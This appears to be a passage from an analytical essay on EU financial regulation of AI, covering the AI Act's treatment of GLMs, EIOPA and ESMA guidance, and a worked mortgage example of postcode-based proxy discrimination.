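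Whether the AI Act treats the models differently depends partly on its definition of an AI system, which turns on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. In 2022 EIOPA had complained that the definition then on the table was so broad that it captured GLMs. Lawmakers settled on different wording, and the Commission issued guidelines on it in 2025, but actuaries still disagree about the result. The AAE (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe, reads those guidelines as leaving GLMs out. The German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), sees considerable room for interpretation. DLA Piper likewise finds the definition hard to apply in financial services. The possible outcomes for the two models are these:

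| Legal position | GLM | Several hundred trees |
|---|---|---|
| GLMs are not AI systems | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| GLMs are AI systems, no exemption | High-risk | High-risk |
| GLMs are AI systems, with EIOPA's exemption | Not high-risk if under human supervision | High-risk |

EIOPA argued that GLMs and GAMs are inherently transparent and do not carry the risks that justify the Act's stricter governance requirements. It also pointed out that GLMs had been used since the 1980s and were not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). The AAE added that supervisors would waste limited resources on models they already understood. The AAE describes itself as independent of the industry, but its members build and approve these models and would have to do much of the extra work.

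On one reading, the exemption is a further step away from neutrality. At present, once a tool counts as AI, its duties depend on its purpose, whatever the technique. EIOPA would name two statistical techniques in the law. An insurer might then stay with a GLM to avoid the high-risk duties, even where another model was more accurate and just as easy to explain. The exemption would also cover a GLM with hundreds of interacting factors but not a short decision tree that a customer could easily follow.

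On the other reading, EIOPA is applying the "same risk" part of the principle, because an opaque model whose mistakes are harder to detect is riskier than a GLM that does the same job.

The choice between these readings depends on which risk one means. An error is less likely to go unnoticed with a GLM, so EIOPA's case is strong on that point. But lawmakers put life and health insurance on the list because bad systems can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination, and an applicant who cannot afford her premium is excluded whichever model produced it. A transparent model makes an unfair price easier to discover but does not make it fair. EIOPA would presumably answer that human supervision and existing insurance law address the remaining risks, but the EBA's comparison left that claim untested for banks. An exemption for any model whose workings a supervisor can check would fit "same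 risk" better than a list of techniques, though it would be harder to apply.

EIOPA's exemption is also inconsistent across sectors. It covers only insurance, because EIOPA's remit goes no further, so a bank that scores borrowers with logistic regression, a kind of GLM, would not benefit. Yet in 2022 EIOPA had asked for equal treatment of small firms across sectors under "same risk, same rules".

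### After the Digital Omnibus

The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. High-risk duties had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. For stand-alone systems, including those used for credit scoring and insurance pricing, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

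Lawmakers seem not to have granted the exemption for GLMs and GAMs. Two days after the date of the regulation, EIOPA asked the Commission for it again in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The request for a formal role in drafting guidelines may matter less, because the Commission had already told the Parliament that it would work closely with the ESAs on interpreting both the Act and financial law.

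In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the AAE's position dated 14 July, Hadjistyllis (2026) expected the Commission's guidelines to determine whether life and health pricing models come under the high-risk rules. The AAE asked the Commission to confirm that GLMs, GAMs and mortality tables are not AI systems, and to accept an actuary's approval under Solvency II as human oversight. It also wanted classification to depend on how autonomous a system is and how much people oversee it.

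That last request conflicts with the Commission's draft, under which human involvement does not affect classification. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is also uncomfortable for actuaries. It is an AI system that reviews life insurance applications using mortality tables and the applicant's age, health and habits. The Commission assumes in this example that the tool is an AI system, so the example does not establish that a GLM doing the same work would be one.

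The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*. They will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The Commission has also promised guidance on how the Act interacts with financial services law. If that guidance treats compliance with a related banking or insurance rule as enough to satisfy the Act, technology-neutral sectoral law will recover some of the role it lost in 2024. But guidance cannot create a derogation, and where the Act provides none, firms will have to meet its requirements separately.

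## Does the principle underplay opacity and bias, and how have the ESAs qualified it?

Critics of technology neutrality in finance argue that a machine-learning model can make a familiar activity riskier, that old rules may have been written for human decision-makers or interpretable models, and that supervisors who treat all tools alike may never examine the new ones closely. Some critics address EU lawmakers or international bodies, while respondents to the consultation on big data raised their concerns directly with the ESAs.

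### Early warnings about opaque algorithms

In their big data report, the European Supervisory Authorities recorded warnings about opacity, the difficulty of knowing why a model produced an output. Some respondents, including consumer representatives, thought individualised products would be harder for customers to compare, and that the problem would grow as machine learning made it harder for firms to explain their offers. A few said the consultation paper had failed to acknowledge that predictions from big data can be flawed, and that machine learning could make decisions less transparent. Others expected AI to make big data tools harder for firms, users and supervisors to understand.

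The ESAs replied that flawed predictions and less transparent decisions "deserve closer monitoring going forward", and that supervisors and firms should develop the capacity to test big data methods to prevent biases and flaws. A supervisor does not need that capacity to read a loan officer's file. The ESAs were therefore in effect accepting that equal protection might require different supervision, although they defended neutral law in the same report.

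Other respondents defended technology neutrality. They argued that a firm that acts against its clients' interests has a conduct problem, whatever technology it uses, and that the risks would materialise only if the existing rules were not properly applied and enforced. This argument is convincing where a breach is easy to recognise, but opacity can hide a breach from the client, the supervisor and even the firm.

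### When the tool changes the risk

Two of the three authorities have since each said that AI can change an activity's risk. ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the provision of retail investment services* (2024) warned that many AI systems are "black boxes" that staff, from control functions to senior management, may not understand, and that biases from training data are often hard to identify and correct. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) stated that AI can create new risks or increase existing ones, particularly because limited explainability can make discriminatory outputs more likely.

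A model can also become less accurate after a firm has approved it, even if nobody changes it. One trained on borrowers' behaviour when interest rates were low, for example, may predict less well once rates rise. EIOPA wants insurers to monitor their systems for this kind of drift.

"Same activity, same risk, same rule" can be defended against the charge that it underplays opacity and bias, because it allows different rules where the risks differ. But someone must first establish how much risk a learned model adds before the principle can be used to decide whether the model needs extra rules. The ESAs also have a weaker claim to this defence, because they left equal risk out of their joint statements of the principle.

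Finance Watch, a non-profit that campaigns for financial reform, sees a more fundamental problem. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, it argued that AI draws conclusions from correlations in data, whereas financial regulation rests on establishing cause and effect in each case. Without causation, it said, rules cannot deliver accountability, responsibility or transparency. Its chief economist, Thierry Philipponnat, had written in March 2025 that AI was testing the same three principles, according to *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025).

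Like AI, the generalised linear models that insurers have long used learn correlations across many customers, and no insurer proves what will cause a particular customer's claim. The contrast between correlation and causation therefore does not distinguish AI from earlier methods. With a complex model, however, an actuary may no longer be able to check whether each correlation makes sense. On this narrower point, Finance Watch argues convincingly that customers, investors and regulators may struggle to detect errors and biases if nobody can explain the output.

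### Rules written for people

The ESAs conceded in their 2018 report that the rules predate the technology. EIOPA's chair conceded the same in her 2022 letter to lawmakers, and EIOPA repeated the point in its 2025 Opinion.

MiFID II's provisions on staff show how rules written for people can be hard to apply to AI. The law attaches importance to the knowledge and competence of employees who give clients information about investments. A chatbot can give the same information, but it has no qualifications or training record to check. ESMA said that a firm using AI for this purpose must maintain the same standard of quality "under heightened vigilance", with controls on the accuracy of the system's inputs and frequent checks on its outputs. This keeps the rule's purpose, but ESMA had to specify what would replace an employee's competence.

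Defenders of technology-neutral law can answer that the most important duties concern outcomes. A duty to treat customers fairly forbids an unfair result whether a person or a machine produces it, so it needs no rewriting for AI.

### A mortgage model and a postcode

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide mortgage applications (the figures here are invented). In one year, 1,000 people from an ethnic minority and 1,000 from the majority apply. The model receives the postcode of each applicant's current home but not their ethnicity. It rejects half of the applicants who live in the north of the city and a tenth of those who live elsewhere.

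| Group | Live in the north | Rejected (50%) | Live elsewhere | Rejected (10%) | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 750 | 375 | 250 | 25 | 400 |
| Majority | 250 | 125 | 750 | 75 | 200 |

The bank rejects 40% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants, although the model treats the two groups identically within each area. This could be proxy discrimination, in which a firm treats a protected group worse by using data that correlate with membership of that group.

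Under the technology-neutral duties the ESAs listed in 2018, a mortgage lender must act honestly, fairly and professionally, assess creditworthiness on accurate information, and keep sound internal controls. It remains fully responsible even if it bought the model from a supplier. Under the GDPR, the applicant should also have access to the logic behind her profile, which may oblige the lender to explain how the model reached its decision. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also apply, but not before December 2027.

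Yet the bank could complete all the usual compliance steps and still miss the fault. Suppose a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. Techniques such as SHAP, which EIOPA mentions, estimate how much each input affected one person's result, and the bank might truthfully tell her that her postcode counted most. Neither she nor an employee reviewing her file would learn that the bank rejects her group twice as often, because the explanation and the file cover only her case.

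To find the gap, the bank has to compare rejection rates between groups, which requires knowing or estimating its applicants' ethnicity. The ESAs noted in 2018 that the GDPR requires explicit consent for processing data on ethnic origin, subject to exceptions, so the bank may well not hold such data. The GDPR's safeguards against misuse of sensitive data can therefore make discrimination harder to detect.

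The bank then has to find the cause of the gap. It could retrain the model without postcodes while keeping the total number of rejections at 600. If the model now rejected 320 minority and 280 majority applicants, postcodes would account for most of the original difference. The bank would also need to check whether the new model predicts repayment as well as the old one. If it does, the bank will struggle to justify using postcodes. Removing them may not be enough, though, because other inputs, such as the shops in an applicant's transaction history, can act as proxies for them. The bank would have to repeat the comparison whenever it retrained the model.

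If the postcode does improve the predictions, the bank still has to consider whether using it is justified. EIOPA cites a test from the Commission's guidance on sex equality in insurance, under which insurers should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and its use is appropriate and necessary. A motor insurer may charge more for cars with powerful engines even if men tend to drive them, but it may not base premiums on the driver's height or weight. By analogy, the bank could more easily justify using the postcode of the house the applicant wants to buy, which affects what the bank could recover by selling the house, than the postcode of her current home, which may reveal little beyond who her neighbours are.

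The duty to act fairly does not specify how to measure fairness either. The model fails "demographic parity", which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. If living in the same area counts as a relevant similarity, it might pass "individual fairness", which requires similar treatment for similar people. EIOPA lists both measures and warns that some group measures may conflict with actuarial fairness, the idea that customers with the same risk should pay the same price.

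So the defenders are right that a duty about outcomes binds the learned model. But to meet that duty, a bank has to run tests the duty does not mention, with data it may not have, against a measure it has to choose itself.

### Whether anyone looks

A supervisor could carry out an ordinary inspection of this bank, find its policies, files and complaints procedure in order, and look no further. Neutrality can be a reason to stop there, although it does not require the supervisor to do so. In the ESAs' 2018 survey on robo-advice, some national authorities cited neutrality when explaining that they supervised automated advisers within the same framework as other firms.

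Some respondents to the big data consultation wanted supervisors to have their own resources, including the ability to review firms' methods. A range of respondents pointed out that supervisors could use big data tools to test other big data tools for shortcomings. Technology neutrality allows this, because the principle concerns what the law requires of firms, and a supervisor may need different methods to enforce the same requirement. Guidance can set out those methods for supervisors and firms without new legislation.

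Finance Watch told the Financial Stability Board that voluntary adoption of good practices would not be enough, and that the Board's members should develop standards for lawmakers to enact. This criticism applies to the voluntary good practices that the ESAs suggested in 2018, but it applies less to guidance that supervisors use when they enforce binding duties.

According to MLex's *Don't delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025), Finance Watch also asked EU lawmakers in July 2025 to treat AI in all retail financial services as high-risk under the AI Act, and to add rules for risks particular to finance that the Act could not adequately address. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, reports that the proposals also included clearer rules on the use of data and stronger rights to human intervention. If lawmakers agreed, the high-risk duties would cover a machine-learning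 model that advises a saver on her retirement money, which the Commission's current draft leaves out.

### From monitoring to guidance

Since 2018 each authority has separately written in more detail about AI while leaving the underlying law neutral. In January 2020 the EBA published a report on big data and advanced analytics in banking, which created no new duties but set out what makes such tools trustworthy, including explainability, traceability and the avoidance of bias.

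In June 2021 EIOPA published principles for ethical AI in insurance. An expert group of outside stakeholders convened by EIOPA wrote them, and they were not EIOPA's own policy (EIOPA, 2021). Milliman's *Artificial intelligence governance principles* lists six: proportionality, fair treatment, transparent and explainable systems, human oversight, careful handling of data and records, and reliable performance. Proportionality and fairness could apply equally well to human underwriters, but human oversight makes sense only for a machine. The principles were not binding, but the law firm CMS (2021) expected them to indicate the direction of future change. It was largely right, since EIOPA's 2025 Opinion covers much of the same ground and reproduces the group's examples of records and fairness measures in an annex, as illustrations.

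ESMA's statement of May 2024, on AI in investment services for retail clients, begins from the neutral position. A firm's management is responsible for its decisions "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools", and the duty to act in clients' best interests applies whatever tools the firm uses. ESMA then goes well beyond its earlier guidelines on suitability, which had already asked firms to test and document the algorithms behind automated advice. It expects firms to do the following:

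- train and validate their systems on relevant, sufficient and representative data;
- test algorithms for accuracy, fairness and reliability, and run periodic stress tests under extreme market conditions;
- tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot or similar system;
- record the data sources, the algorithms, the decision-making processes and any later modifications;
- control employees' use of outside tools such as ChatGPT, even where managers do not know about it.

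ESMA also wrote that using AI in investment advice and portfolio management "requires a heightened level of diligence". This is a higher standard of care for the same activity, which fits "same activity, same risk, same rule" only because ESMA believes that AI adds risk. ESMA names lack of explainability among those risks but does not say how well a firm must be able to explain a particular recommendation.

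EIOPA came closer to answering that question in August 2025, when it announced its Opinion and described the existing insurance rules as "technologically neutral principles" (EIOPA, 2025). The Opinion sets no new requirements and notes that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. Insurers may rely on their existing complaints procedures and adapt their existing risk management. They should first assess how each AI system could affect customers and the firm, then choose safeguards to match.

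EIOPA's guidance on explanation is specific to AI. It says insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove biases from their data, including unlawful proxies, and should be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully. They can choose an interpretable model, use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, or apply a tool such as SHAP to a complex model if they document the tool's limits. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a full account of how the system works, and customers who ask should be told in plain language how it influenced a decision that materially affects them. If there is no suitable alternative to an opaque system, an insurer may compensate with stronger safeguards and more human oversight.

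EIOPA's Opinion does not cover systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, to avoid overlapping rules. Until the Act's high-risk duties take effect, AI systems that price life and health insurance appear to be covered by neither those duties nor EIOPA's detailed guidance, while a motor insurer's pricing model is covered by the guidance. Insurance law applies to both, but there is less to supplement it for the systems that lawmakers singled out as the most sensitive.

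### The insurers' objections

Insurers thought EIOPA's draft had already gone too far. Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) argued that existing law was sufficient and that constant use of "should" would turn supervisory expectations into obligations. Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, wanted EIOPA to delete anything the cited laws did not explicitly cover, or at least to label it as only a suggestion. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *EIOPA Consultation* (2025) instead welcomed the draft as pragmatic and found that it avoided unnecessary additional requirements, though the association wanted a clearer boundary between AI and traditional actuarial models.

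According to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), EIOPA answered that "should" was usual in its guidance and did not imply a binding obligation. This is legally correct, but in practice an insurer whose supervisor consults the Opinion will probably need a good reason to depart from it. The underlying disagreement is about how much a duty such as "act fairly" already requires. If it requires insurers to check for proxies, EIOPA has only spelled that out. If it does not, existing law has a gap, which is difficult to reconcile with Insurance Europe's claim that existing law suffices.

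Insurance Europe was more persuasive on bias. EIOPA's draft had referred to data "free of bias", and the federation replied that this was unrealistic because a firm may discover a bias only after the model has run. The mortgage example supports this objection, since the problem appears in the rejection rates and not in any single record. In the final text, EIOPA asks for "reasonable efforts" instead. The federation also wanted EIOPA to delete the fairness measures, arguing that they had no specific link to insurance, and several of EIOPA's examples are indeed about recruitment. EIOPA kept the measures but advised treating them with caution.

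The guidance is hardest to apply to generative AI. Insurance Europe pointed out that nobody can usually explain in simple terms why a large language model made a particular choice, and said that a strict requirement to explain such choices could keep insurers from using these models. EIOPA's allowance for compensating safeguards expressly covers systems that process text, images or video. The Opinion therefore permits some AI systems that nobody can fully explain, if people monitor them more closely. That condition will be harder to meet for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. EIOPA does list a system's capacity to act autonomously among the factors insurers should weigh when assessing its impact, and it plans more detailed guidance on specific kinds of AI system.

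Guidance has not always been quicker than legislation. EIOPA issued its Opinion more than seven years after the ESAs promised closer monitoring, and a year after the AI Act became law. But the Opinion could be used at once, while the Act's high-risk duties are still a year away. In August 2027, two years after the Opinion's publication, EIOPA will examine how national authorities supervise insurers' AI.
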